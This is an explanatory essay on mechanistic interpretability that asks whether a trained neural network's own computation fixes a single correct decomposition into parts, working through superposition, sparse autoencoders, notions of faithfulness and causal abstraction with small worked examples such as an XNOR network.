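# Arguments that a neural network's own computation fixes one correct decomposition

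## Trained networks and the ways of dividing them into parts

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which an automatic training process tunes until the function does some task well. Today's chatbots run on these networks. Developers design the training process but not the steps by which the trained network reaches its answers, so researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to work out those steps afterwards. They usually start by dividing the network into parts and then study what each part does. Several methods of division give different parts for the same network, and researchers disagree about whether one of these divisions has to be the right one.

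### Parameters and activations

Most of a network consists of two operations in alternation. One is multiplication by a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, which makes each output number a weighted sum of the input numbers. The other is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each of those sums separately. A common choice, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Without this second step a long stack of matrices would collapse into a single matrix. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the standard block as

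$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $h$ is the incoming list of numbers, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are lists of constants and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. A neuron is one coordinate in the middle of this formula: one row of $W_1$, one constant from $b_1$, and $\sigma$.

The matrices and constants are the network's parameters, also called weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the network runs. Even a small language model has tens of millions of them. The activations are the numbers the network computes at its internal layers for one input, so a different sentence produces different activations from the same parameters. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the activations at layer zero as the input, those at each later layer as a fixed function of the previous layer's activations, and those at the last layer as the output.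 Someone who has the parameters can therefore recompute every activation for any input. But a record of activations generally isn't enough to recover the parameters, because it covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which also have attention heads between the blocks described above. Attention heads are small units that move information from one position in the text to another. Heads and blocks all add their results to a running total, the residual stream, from which later layers take their input.

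### Why single neurons make poor parts

The obvious candidates for parts are the units of the network's architecture, such as neurons, attention heads and layers. Early work on image networks concentrated on neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) connects this approach to the old "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which holds that the single nerve cell is the brain's basic working unit. Neurons sometimes work well as parts. In a good case, as Barez and colleagues describe it, a neuron would activate strongly whenever the text contains the word "blue" and stay near zero otherwise, and changing its value would push the output towards or away from blue things.

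Most neurons correspond less neatly to a single concept. The same neuron often has a large activation for several concepts that look unrelated to a person, and changing its value affects the model's behaviour on all of them. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*. Attention heads have the same problem. Whole layers are too coarse, since one layer does many things at once and some representations seem to spread over several layers. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally decompose into their architectural components.

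The usual explanation for neurons with several uses is the superposition hypothesis. A feature, loosely, is some property of the input that the activations represent. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and its activations represent 5,000 features, there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. Each feature can instead have a *direction*, a particular pattern of values across all the neurons, because a space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than axes. The overlaps between directions cause little interference as long as only a few features are present at once. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons with several uses can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

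Neurons do exist in the network's formula, and anyone can compute their values exactly. But when a neuron has five uses, a researcher cannot tell from a large value which use applies, and an account of the network that treats such neurons as its parts has this ambiguity throughout.

### The main kinds of decomposition

A decomposition divides a network's activations or parameters into parts that are meant to explain what the network does. These parts have various names, but are all called "components" here.

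A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to produce some behaviour. A standard example is a pair of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, so that after the sequence A B C A B the model predicts C. This definition does not specify what the parts are. Barez and colleagues allow them to be either attention heads and blocks or features, so researchers usually choose one of the other kinds of decomposition before looking for a circuit.

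A dictionary is a learned list of directions in activation space, meant to rebuild each activation vector by adding up a few entries, each multiplied by some strength. The most common tool for learning one, the sparse autoencoder, is a small neural network whose training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total strength of the entries used. The list is normally several times longer than the activation vector, to make room for superposition. The researcher chooses its length, which affects what the entries represent. A short dictionary may have one entry that covers "bank" in every sense, while a longer one has separate entries for investment banks and river banks. This is called feature splitting. The rebuilding is also imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues recount a 2024 test on GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading language models, in which researchers replaced activations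 with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A transcoder is a simpler, sparse replacement for a network layer. Researchers train it to predict the layer's output from the layer's input, with only a few of the transcoder's entries active at a time. It describes a step from one state of the network to another, whereas a dictionary describes the state at one point. But its internal mechanism differs from the layer's. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can produce the same output by different internal algorithms, so a transcoder may have parts with no counterpart in the original layer.

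The newest approach divides the parameters themselves. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into pieces that add up to the original weights, and trained the split so that only a few pieces matter on any one input. Each piece is a rank-one matrix with one input direction $v$ and one output direction $u$, and it turns an activation vector $x$ into $(v \cdot x)\,u$. It measures how much of $v$ is present in $x$ and adds that much of $u$ to the result. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes such pieces as reading one direction and writing another. The term "reading" is now common, and it means only taking a weighted sum.

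Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add to the list of proposed units the geometry of activity across populations of neurons and the paths this activity traces over time. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues for units that are products of a "role" vector and a "filler" vector, roughly a slot and what occupies it. It also warns that an analysis that starts from the wrong units will fail, however careful it is. Hu and colleagues conclude that a researcher's choice of unit is a hypothesis about the network, which evidence can count against. They observe that researchers tend not to treat it as one and assume the network is organised at whatever level their method happened to give promising results.

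Much of the evidence comes from interventions, in which a researcher sets an internal quantity to a chosen value, lets the rest of the computation run as normal, and observes the result. An ablation is an intervention that wholly or partly removes a component, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value. If the model normally gives the correct next word a score of 5, but gives it a score of 1 after a researcher ablates an attention head, the head's effect on that input is the difference, 4.

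### One vector, two divisions

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and on some input both have activation 1, so the activation vector is (1,1). One researcher describes this vector as two parts, one unit of the horizontal direction (1,0) plus one unit of the vertical direction (0,1). Another describes it as a single part, one unit of the diagonal direction (1,1). Both descriptions reproduce the vector exactly, but removing a part means something different in each. Ablating the horizontal part leaves (0,1), while ablating the diagonal part leaves the zero vector.

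Which of these the network "uses" depends on what the next layer does, so we can't tell from the vector alone. We can compare two possible next layers, writing the two activations as $a_1$ and $a_2$.

- The next layer has two neurons, which compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_2)$ and feed separate outputs. If a researcher changes the vector from (1,1) to (2,0), both outputs change.
- The next layer has one neuron, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - 1)$. It gives 1 for (1,1), and it also gives 1 for (2,0). Only the sum matters, so only the position along the diagonal makes any difference downstream.

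The activation vector was (1,1) in both networks, but the first seems to use the two axes and the second the diagonal.

If the next layer contains all three neurons, the horizontal, vertical and diagonal directions could each be counted as parts, since the network computes something from each. But the activation vector is not simply the sum of all three, because adding one unit of each gives (2,2), twice the original vector. Bushnaq makes the general point in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that being able to read each feature off the activations along some direction does not guarantee that the activations are the sum of all the features, though researchers often assume it does.

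The vector's location in the network also matters a little. Immediately after a ReLU, the axes are special because the function acted on each coordinate separately. In the residual stream, nothing singles out the axes, and one could rotate the whole space and adjust the neighbouring matrices to compensate without changing any output. Even after a ReLU, the axes are special only in how the two numbers were produced, and the one-neuron layer above still responds to the diagonal.

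In an example from Chughtai and Bushnaq's *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed* (2025), one layer of a network represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape independently. A sparse autoencoder with four dictionary entries, trained on that layer's activations, will learn one entry for each kind of object, because then only one entry is active at a time, whereas separate entries for colour and shape would need two. The four entries reconstruct the activations without error, but they are the wrong parts if the right parts are the ones the later layers read. Inspecting that layer's activations alone would not reveal the mistake.

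### The question

Looking downstream helped with the two-neuron layer. The question is whether it helps enough in general for a network's own computation to settle which division into parts is right. More precisely, if we know all of a network's parameters and ignore differences in the names or order of the parts, is there at most one division that is true to how the network produces its outputs?

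People who work with neural networks often find it natural to think that a network's computation fixes one correct decomposition, because so little of the network is hidden from them. If two researchers disagree about its parts, it can seem that the answer must be in the file that stores the network. Someone who studies a brain has to infer its workings from incomplete recordings and from disturbances with side effects. Hu and colleagues give the example of the zebra finch, a songbird. Briefly silencing one region of its brain disrupts the song at once, yet permanent damage to the same region causes only a passing deficit, so the first result partly reflected the shock to other circuits. Ablating part of a network can have side effects too, since later components sometimes make up for the loss, but the researcher can watch this happen. Researchers can inspect every parameter and every activation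 on every input, and they can run the same input a thousand times with one number changed and all the others held fixed. Sharkey and colleagues say this level of access and control is not possible in biological systems.

Chughtai and Bushnaq come close to saying that a network's own computation fixes one correct decomposition. They write that the weights contain the model's whole functional structure because the weights are the model, and they add in a footnote that a model "surely has some ground truth set of features it uses". Bushnaq and colleagues, writing a year later, are more guarded. They note that a network's parameters are one long vector with no obvious division into parts, and that a person would first have to accept the philosophical claim that "ground truth" mechanisms exist at all in networks larger than toy models. Barez and colleagues list among the field's open problems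 whether researchers should expect a unique mechanistic description or accept several.

Two rival accounts of a brain may both survive because nobody can make the measurement that would separate them, but complete access to a network rules out missing data as the reason two divisions of it survive. Even so, the network's file holds numbers and the order in which to combine them, without marking where one part stops and the next begins. The person looking at (1,1) had the entire vector but still needed a rule for which sums count as parts. The next layer's weights supplied one in the two simple cases, but in the third they gave three candidates for two dimensions. Anyone arguing that the computation fixes a single decomposition has to state the rule and explain why it comes from the network rather than from the researcher.

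## The claim that one division is correct, and the general argument for it

Monism is the view that at most one decomposition of a given network is faithful, not counting trivial variants. Pluralists hold that two decompositions can be equally faithful without being trivial variants of each other.

If monism claims only that a network has at most one correct division, it would still be true of a network that has none, as might be the case for one that memorised its training examples one by one. The claim that there is exactly one also requires that a correct division exists, which needs its own support. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examine a claim of this stronger sort in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, namely that sparse autoencoders can find a unique and complete list of "atomic" features, which contain no smaller features. They found that larger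 dictionaries had entries with information that smaller ones lacked, and that entries which looked basic could be broken down further. This counts against the tool more than against monism, since one division could be correct even if no sparse autoencoder finds it.

### What has to be unique

A network has one set of weights and computes one function from inputs to outputs, but neither fact gives it a unique set of parts. Different algorithms can compute the same function. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2). It used a method based on Fourier transforms, whereas a person might simply carry. Two people who agree on every step of an algorithm can still disagree about whether steps three and four make up one part or two.

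Trivial variants of a division differ only in labels, order or scale factors that cancel. If a component reads direction $v$ and writes direction $u$, doubling $v$ and halving $u$ leaves the output unchanged, because $(2v \cdot x)\,\tfrac{u}{2} = (v \cdot x)\,u$. As a rough test, two divisions are real rivals if their parts cannot be paired so that removing either member of a pair has the same effect on every input. The two divisions of the vector (1,1) are rivals by this test, since removing the diagonal part has a different effect from removing the horizontal or the vertical one.

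The strength of monism depends on how many differences a monist counts as trivial. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical standards for the field, allows for uniqueness "up to permissible symmetries" and gives rotations of the representation space as an example. Counting rotations as trivial makes monism easier to defend but a much weaker claim. A rotation can turn the horizontal and vertical axes into the two diagonals, so there would no longer be a correct answer about which directions the network uses.

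The monist also has to deal with size. A division into fifty parts and one that merges those fifty into ten groups are not trivial variants, but they don't really compete either. One could ask for the smallest parts only, which is the purpose of the word "atomic". Among whole numbers, for example, 12 equals both 2 × 6 and 3 × 4, but if the factors must not break down any further, only 2 × 2 × 3 is left, apart from the order. This uniqueness is a theorem about whole numbers, and it fails in some other number systems. Among numbers of the form $a + b\sqrt{-5}$, with $a$ and $b$ whole, 6 equals both $2 \times 3$ and $(1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$, and none of these four factors breaks down further. So asking for atomic parts doesn't guarantee that there is only one list of them, and a monist about networks needs a further argument that there is.

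### What "faithful" can mean

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". "Faithful" has at least three meanings, which a very small network can illustrate. It takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The output $y$ is the distance between $a$ and $b$. For inputs 5 and 2, the hidden values are 3 and 0, and the output is 3.

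An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the network. "Find the larger number and subtract the smaller" matches the network's output on every input, but the network never finds the larger number, and no hidden value equals 5 or 2.

*Mechanistic faithfulness* requires an explanation to match how the network produces its outputs, including what happens when someone changes a part. The explanation "measure how far $a$ exceeds $b$, measure how far $b$ exceeds $a$, and add the results" gives the right hidden values and correctly predicts that holding $h_1$ at zero will make the output zero whenever $a$ is larger.

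*Parameter-faithfulness* requires the components of a weight decomposition to add up exactly to the network's parameters. This stops a researcher from leaving out whatever the components fail to capture. It rules out very little else, because any weight matrix $W$ can be split using any matrix $A$ of the same shape, as $W = A + (W - A)$. For example, a weight of 5 can be split into 2 and 3, or into 100 and −95.

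Endlessly many decompositions satisfy behavioural faithfulness, and the same is true of parameter-faithfulness. Monism is therefore plausible only as a claim about mechanistic faithfulness, perhaps with parameter-faithfulness as an extra condition.

### The argument and its first premise

The general argument for monism is short.

1. A trained network performs one definite computation.
2. A faithful decomposition must match that computation.
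3. Two decompositions that are not trivial variants cannot both match it.

It follows that at most one decomposition is faithful. The argument is valid, so a pluralist has to reject a premise.

Premise 1 is plainly true of the trace, the complete record of the arithmetic on a given input. On inputs 5 and 2, the small network subtracts to get 3 and −3, turns the −3 into 0, and adds 3 and 0. The weights and the input determine every step. Every network has a trace for every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the trace the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. They add that it usually isn't a good explanation, since it is neither concise nor illuminating. For one of today's large language models, the trace would have billions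 of lines per word.

In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which a computation can be analyzed: its goal, the algorithm that achieves the goal, and the physical implementation of the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this distinction to place a network's matrix multiplications at the level of implementation, where researchers already know essentially everything. Researchers don't look for parts at this level, and when they talk about what a network computes, they mean the goal or the algorithm.

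"Computation" in the argument could mean the trace or the algorithm. Suppose it means the trace. If a decomposition only has to be consistent with every line of the trace to match it, many decompositions match, because the same lines can be grouped in different ways, and premise 3 is false. If a decomposition has to list every line as a separate part, only one matches. But that decomposition is the list of arithmetic operations that researchers wanted to get away from, and by this standard every circuit and dictionary is unfaithful.

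If "computation" instead means the algorithm, premise 3 becomes more plausible, because an algorithm has steps and a decomposition can get them wrong. But premise 1 is no longer obvious. The network's definite arithmetic does not show that it runs exactly one algorithm, or that the algorithm has exactly one set of parts. The argument seems compelling if one takes "computation" to mean the trace in premise 1 and the algorithm in premise 3.

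Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest a link between the levels, writing that a network's properties supervene on low-level mathematical facts about it. This means that two networks can't differ in those properties without differing in the low-level facts. That is hard to dispute, but monism doesn't follow from it, because identical networks could share several faithful decompositions. In the same way, 12 has a fixed set of factorizations, which includes both 2 × 6 and 3 × 4.

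### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ur-explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give the most explicit philosophical case for a single target. They start from the fact that trained networks often do well on inputs they were not trained on. To do this, a network has to pick up regularities in its training data, which are patterns that allow a shorter description. A long table of a pendulum's positions, for example, reduces to an equation and a starting point. They conclude that a network that generalises has internal structure that an explanation can expose.

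They call the idealised explanation in terms of this structure the *ur-explanation*, from the German prefix for "original". It consists of computations over the network's learned representations and is relative to a range of inputs. In the small network above, if $a$ is never less than $b$, then $h_2$ is always zero and the ur-explanation needs to include only $a - b$. A monist who adopts the idea therefore gets one decomposition for each combination of network and input range.

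A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. In the formal definition, the explanation gives activations $s_i$ for each layer $i$, and it is faithful to the extent that these closely match the network's activations $x_i$ at every layer over the chosen data.

A footnote to the definition refers to an argument that the ur-explanation is unique. In the version Ayonrinde and Jaburi published in conference proceedings, the cross-reference is broken and prints as "??". The longer version gives the argument in an appendix, which adapts the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism. That argument usually goes as follows.

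- Scientific theories make accurate predictions about new cases.
- If the theories were far from the truth, this success would be a miracle.
- It is better to accept an ordinary explanation than a miracle.
- So our best theories are approximately true, and the things they describe, such as electrons, are real.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument twice. First, they treat the network as the theory. It predicts new cases very well, so its representations probably correspond to real things in the world, and it contains an ur-explanation. Then they treat the researcher's explanation as the theory. If that explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations pass tests for being representations, it would be a great coincidence if the explanation did not roughly correspond to the ur-explanation.

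In the appendix, uniqueness comes up only in the closing summary, which states that ur-explanations "are to be unique". No step of the argument supports this claim. A no-miracles argument gives a reason to think that a successful theory is close to the truth, but not that only one theory is. Physicists can write classical mechanics in terms of forces or energy and get the same predictions, so the success of those predictions doesn't favour either version.

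Perhaps the definition of faithfulness supplies the missing step. If an explanation has to match the activations at every layer, rivals might fail to match. "Find the larger number and subtract the smaller" does fail, because its intermediate values are wrong. But compare two divisions of the hidden layer that both get the values right. One has the parts $h_1$ and $h_2$:

$$(h_1, h_2) = h_1\,(1,0) + h_2\,(0,1).$$

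The other has the signed difference $d = a - b$ and a correction:

$$(h_1, h_2) = d\,(1,0) + h_2\,(1,1).$$

The second division computes $a$ minus $b$ and, if $b$ is larger, adds twice the shortfall. Since $h_1 - h_2$ always equals $a - b$, this division gives exactly the right hidden values on every input. The table shows an example with $a = 2$ and $b = 5$.

| | Two excesses | Difference and correction |
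|---|---|---|
| Size of each part | $h_1 = 0$, $h_2 = 3$ | $d = -3$, $h_2 = 3$ |
| Hidden layer as rebuilt | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Output | 0 + 3 = 3 | −3 + 6 = 3 |
| Output without the part along (1,0) | 3 | 6 |
| Output without the other part | 0 | −3 |

Both divisions get a perfect score on the formal definition, and the last two rows show that the difference between them is not trivial. The definition rules out an algorithm with the wrong intermediate values, but it doesn't distinguish between groupings of the same values. The second use of the no-miracles argument supports both explanations equally, since both predict every activation.

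The tests for representations don't help much here either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take three of them from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about some property, the network must use this information, and patching in activations from another input must be able to make the network misrepresent the property. All the parts in the table carry information about $a$ and $b$. Removing any of them spoils the output on some inputs, and patching in a different value shifts the output by a predictable amount.

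There are sensible reasons to prefer the division into $h_1$ and $h_2$, but each adds a criterion to the definition that someone would have to justify. Each part is the output of one neuron, and at most one part is active at a time. Removing $d$ or the correction also leaves the hidden layer at (3,3) or (−3,0), which no input produces. Preferring single neurons is a poor general rule, because most neurons in large networks have many unrelated uses.

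Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for more than matching numbers, writing in their discussion that an explanation must be faithful to the network's causal structure at each stage. The two divisions also have much of this structure in common. Under both, setting the hidden layer to any pair of values makes the output their sum. They differ only in which changes count as removing one part. Causal abstraction, a theory of interventions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite, is a more developed attempt to specify what matching a network's causal structure requires.

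Another awkward consequence of the definition is that the trace counts as perfectly faithful, because it matches every activation exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would reject it as a good explanation because it isn't compact and doesn't mention learned features, but these requirements are separate from faithfulness as they define it. They also hold that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and purposes. This is consistent with a unique ur-explanation if human explanations all approximate one target, but then the network would have to determine that target without help from the interpreter's concepts and purposes.

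### Who accepts monism and who rejects it

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that only one decomposition is correct, and other researchers assume it. Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", and report broad agreement that how to "correctly decompose networks into atomic units" is still a central problem. This language suggests that there is one right answer, but they don't argue for it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "feature" can refer to a neuron, a direction, a dictionary entry or a node in a circuit, and attributes this to real disagreement about "the right level of analysis". Researchers who disagree about which level is right can still all assume that there is one right level.

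Some statements sound like pluralism but don't rule out a single correct decomposition. Hu and colleagues write that dictionary features are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity and are underdetermined as mechanisms, but this is a claim about what one method produces. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature found for some concept may be only one of many internal representations of it. A monist can agree, because if a network stores the same concept in several places, the one correct decomposition would list them all.

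Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea of a "One True Decomposition". They trace it to the talk of joints in Sharkey and colleagues' review and to the phrase "the true, disentangled features" in a 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves. They think this language carries an unexamined assumption that a network has a unique and natural decomposition, whatever one is trying to explain. In their view, the assumption affects how researchers interpret their results. For instance, feature splitting looks like a defect in sparse autoencoders if there is one correct list of features, but it may be harmless if there isn't.

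Williams and colleagues draw their main argument from biology, where mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a basic step or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more mechanistic or more real than the other, and which one matters depends on the researcher's goals. They conclude that researchers should judge decompositions of networks by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well they match a unique "real" structure. They grant in a footnote that some interpretability researchers already seem to think this way.

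The biological example refutes monism in its plainest form, since a coarse and a fine decomposition can both be faithful. But ion channels are parts of nerve cells, so the two descriptions fit together into one hierarchy, and a monist could still say that a network has at most one correct hierarchy. To refute that view, a pluralist needs divisions that cut across each other, as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 do. Feature splitting may or may not provide them. The two narrow entries for "bank" fit inside the broad one if together they cover exactly what it covered, but not if they also take in material from elsewhere. The appeal to researchers' goals is also less decisive than it looks, since a monist can reply that some decompositions support prediction and intervention better because they are closer to the network's real structure.

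*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* combines pluralism with a limited kind of uniqueness. It states that a network has no single correct explanation, because the right type of description depends on one's purposes. But it holds that there is an objective best answer once a researcher has specified three things: a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the network, a class $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations, and a measure $D$ of error. The best explanation $e$ is then the one with the smallest average error

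$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[\,D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right],$$

where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to question $q$ about the network and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives. If only one explanation in the class reaches the minimum, apart from permitted symmetries, the task is identifiable.

Suppose the questions are about what the small network would output for every possible setting of its hidden layer. Both divisions in the table give correct answers to all of them, so they tie. A researcher could break the tie by allowing only explanations whose parts are single neurons, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating such a restriction as an assumption, not a finding. On this account, whether there is a single correct division depends on both the network and the task, whereas monism holds that it depends on the network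 alone.

Realists, who believe that a network implements one particular algorithm, can accept the paper's argument and keep their view, but they need evidence that singles that algorithm out. Strictly, this is a point about what researchers can know, and there could be one true algorithm that nobody can identify. That position is harder to defend for neural networks than for brains, because researchers have complete access to a network. If two decompositions did equally well on every question about activations and interventions, a realist would have to say what fact about the network makes only one of them true.

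## The argument from interventions on the network

Anyone looking for a fact that makes one decomposition true and its rivals false will probably start with interventions. The causal argument for monism has three premises.

1. Many descriptions match what a network does, but few of them also predict what happens when someone changes its internal values.
2. The true mechanism is the description that predicts the result of every such change.
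3. Two descriptions that are not trivial variants cannot both do this.

It follows that interventions rule out all but one decomposition. Premise 2 is close to a standard that many researchers already use. Barez and colleagues consider a high-level description causally correct if interventions on it have the same effects as interventions on the low-level system. Whether premise 3 is true depends on what "the same effects" means, which the theory of causal abstraction defines exactly.

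### Causal models and causal abstraction

A causal model is a list of variables, the values each one can take, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from other variables. A neural network is a causal model in which each activation is a variable and its rule is a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear function. Most algorithms can also be written as causal models. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant.

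In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher runs the network on a "source" input and records the activations of some neurons. She then runs the same network on a "base" input while holding those neurons at the recorded values. Each group of neurons held this way therefore takes only values that some input produces.

Causal abstraction relates a low-level model $\mathcal{L}$, such as a network, to a high-level model $\mathcal{H}$, such as an algorithm. It needs an alignment map $\tau$, which translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a second map $\omega$, which pairs interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the condition as

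$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ under consideration. On the left, someone intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, she makes the matching intervention on the algorithm and runs that. If the two sides always agree, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. In the simplest version, called constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons. The groups don't overlap, and some neurons may belong to no group.

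### A network that implements three gates

An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a circuit with four inputs and three such gates:

$$B_1 = \mathrm{XNOR}(A_1, A_2), \quad B_2 = \mathrm{XNOR}(A_3, A_4), \quad C = \mathrm{XNOR}(B_1, B_2).$$

The circuit checks whether two pairs show the same relation, so $C$ is 1 if the items match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. Psychologists use a version of this task, with pictures of shapes and faces, to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals.

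The network has four inputs, two layers of four neurons and one output. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and applies ReLU. The first matrix contains two copies of a smaller matrix $M$ and zeros everywhere else.

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \quad W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} M & 0 \\ 0 & M \end{bmatrix} \quad W_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \quad W_3 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & -0.99 & -0.99 \end{bmatrix}$$

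(Geiger, Harding and Icard print the last two entries of $W_3$ without minus signs, but the network then gives the wrong answer when both pairs differ. The minus signs do appear in the output formula for a similar network that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe.)

The first layer computes $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, and does the same for the second pair with $h_3$ and $h_4$. Let $p = h_1 + h_2$, which is the distance between $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let $q = h_3 + h_4$. The second layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p)$, $p$ and $q$, and the output is

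$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(|p-q| - 0.99p - 0.99q).$$

In the alignment map, each $A_i$ corresponds to the input $x_i$. $B_1$ corresponds to the neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ together and is 1 if they are equal. $B_2$ corresponds to $h_3$ and $h_4$ in the same way. $C$ is 1 if $y$ is at most 0. The second layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

| First pair | Second pair | $p$ | $q$ | $y$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
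| matches | matches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| differs | matches | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| matches | differs | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| differs | differs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In one interchange intervention, the base input is (1,1,0,1). The first pair matches and the second differs, so the answer is normally 0. The intervention replaces $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their values from a run on the source input (1,0,0,0), where the first pair differs. This changes $p$ from 0 to 1, which makes $y$ equal to 0 and the answer 1. In the circuit, the matching intervention sets $B_1$ to 0. Since $B_2$ is also 0, the last gate gives 1, as the network did.

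Interventions can rule out a rival circuit even when it gives the same outputs as the original. Suppose a rival compares $A_1$ with $A_3$ and $A_2$ with $A_4$, then compares the results. It matches the original on all sixteen inputs, because both circuits output 1 exactly when the number of ones is even. But the inputs (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0) produce the same first layer, with every neuron at zero, although $A_1$ equals $A_3$ only in the first input. No group of hidden neurons can therefore represent the comparison of $A_1$ with $A_3$, which the rival requires.

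Interventions can also show that a component merely carries the right information. One second-layer neuron always equals $p$, so someone who only recorded activations might mistake it for $B_1$. On the input (1,0,0,0), the neuron's value is 1 and the network's answer is 0. If the neuron were $B_1$, setting it to 0 (its value for a matching pair) would change the answer to 1. Instead, $y$ rises from 0.01 to 1 and the answer stays at 0, because the neuron that computes $p - q$ still gets its input from the first layer.

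Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues ran code to compare an algorithm with a network they built by hand, which compares pairs drawn from three shapes. The algorithm and the network agreed on all 81 inputs, all 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and all 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. Premise 1 therefore seems safe, at least in small networks.

### Recoding the variables

Trained networks rarely have such convenient groups of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe earlier work on a network trained for the same task. The researchers found no grouping of neurons that matched the circuit, but they did find a match after rotating a hidden layer, which means describing its activations along different axes.

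In an example from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, two hidden neurons encode two inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mix of both inputs. The next step undoes the rotation and checks whether both inputs are 1. Describing the hidden layer in the rotated coordinates seems harmless, since it loses no information and makes the calculation easier to follow.

A rotation is a one-to-one recoding, meaning that each state of the old variables corresponds to exactly one state of the new ones. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any such recoding satisfies the condition for matching interventions, as long as sufficiently complicated changes to the old model count as interventions. They call the two models "equivalent (and inter-translatable) descriptions of the same causal setup".

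Geiger, Harding and Icard's second example applies this to the three gates. Their recoded model has the same inputs and output, but its intermediate variables are

$$D_1 = \mathrm{XNOR}(A_1, A_2), \quad D_2 = \mathrm{XNOR}(\mathrm{XNOR}(A_1, A_2), \mathrm{XNOR}(A_3, A_4)),$$

and $C$ simply copies $D_2$. So $D_2$ computes the whole answer from the four inputs, and nothing uses $D_1$. The recoding is

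$$(a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4, d_1, d_2, c) \mapsto (a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4, d_1, \mathrm{XNOR}(d_1, d_2), c).$$

It works because $D_2$ records whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree. Anyone who knows $B_1$, and whether $B_2$ agrees with it, can work out $B_2$.

The two models respond differently when someone sets their first intermediate variable. The table shows this for the input (1,1,0,1).

| | Three-gate circuit | Recoded model |
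|---|---|---|
| Intermediate variables | $B_1 = 1$, $B_2 = 0$ | $D_1 = 1$, $D_2 = 0$ |
| Output | 0 | 0 |
| Output after setting $B_1$ or $D_1$ to 0 | 1 | 0 |

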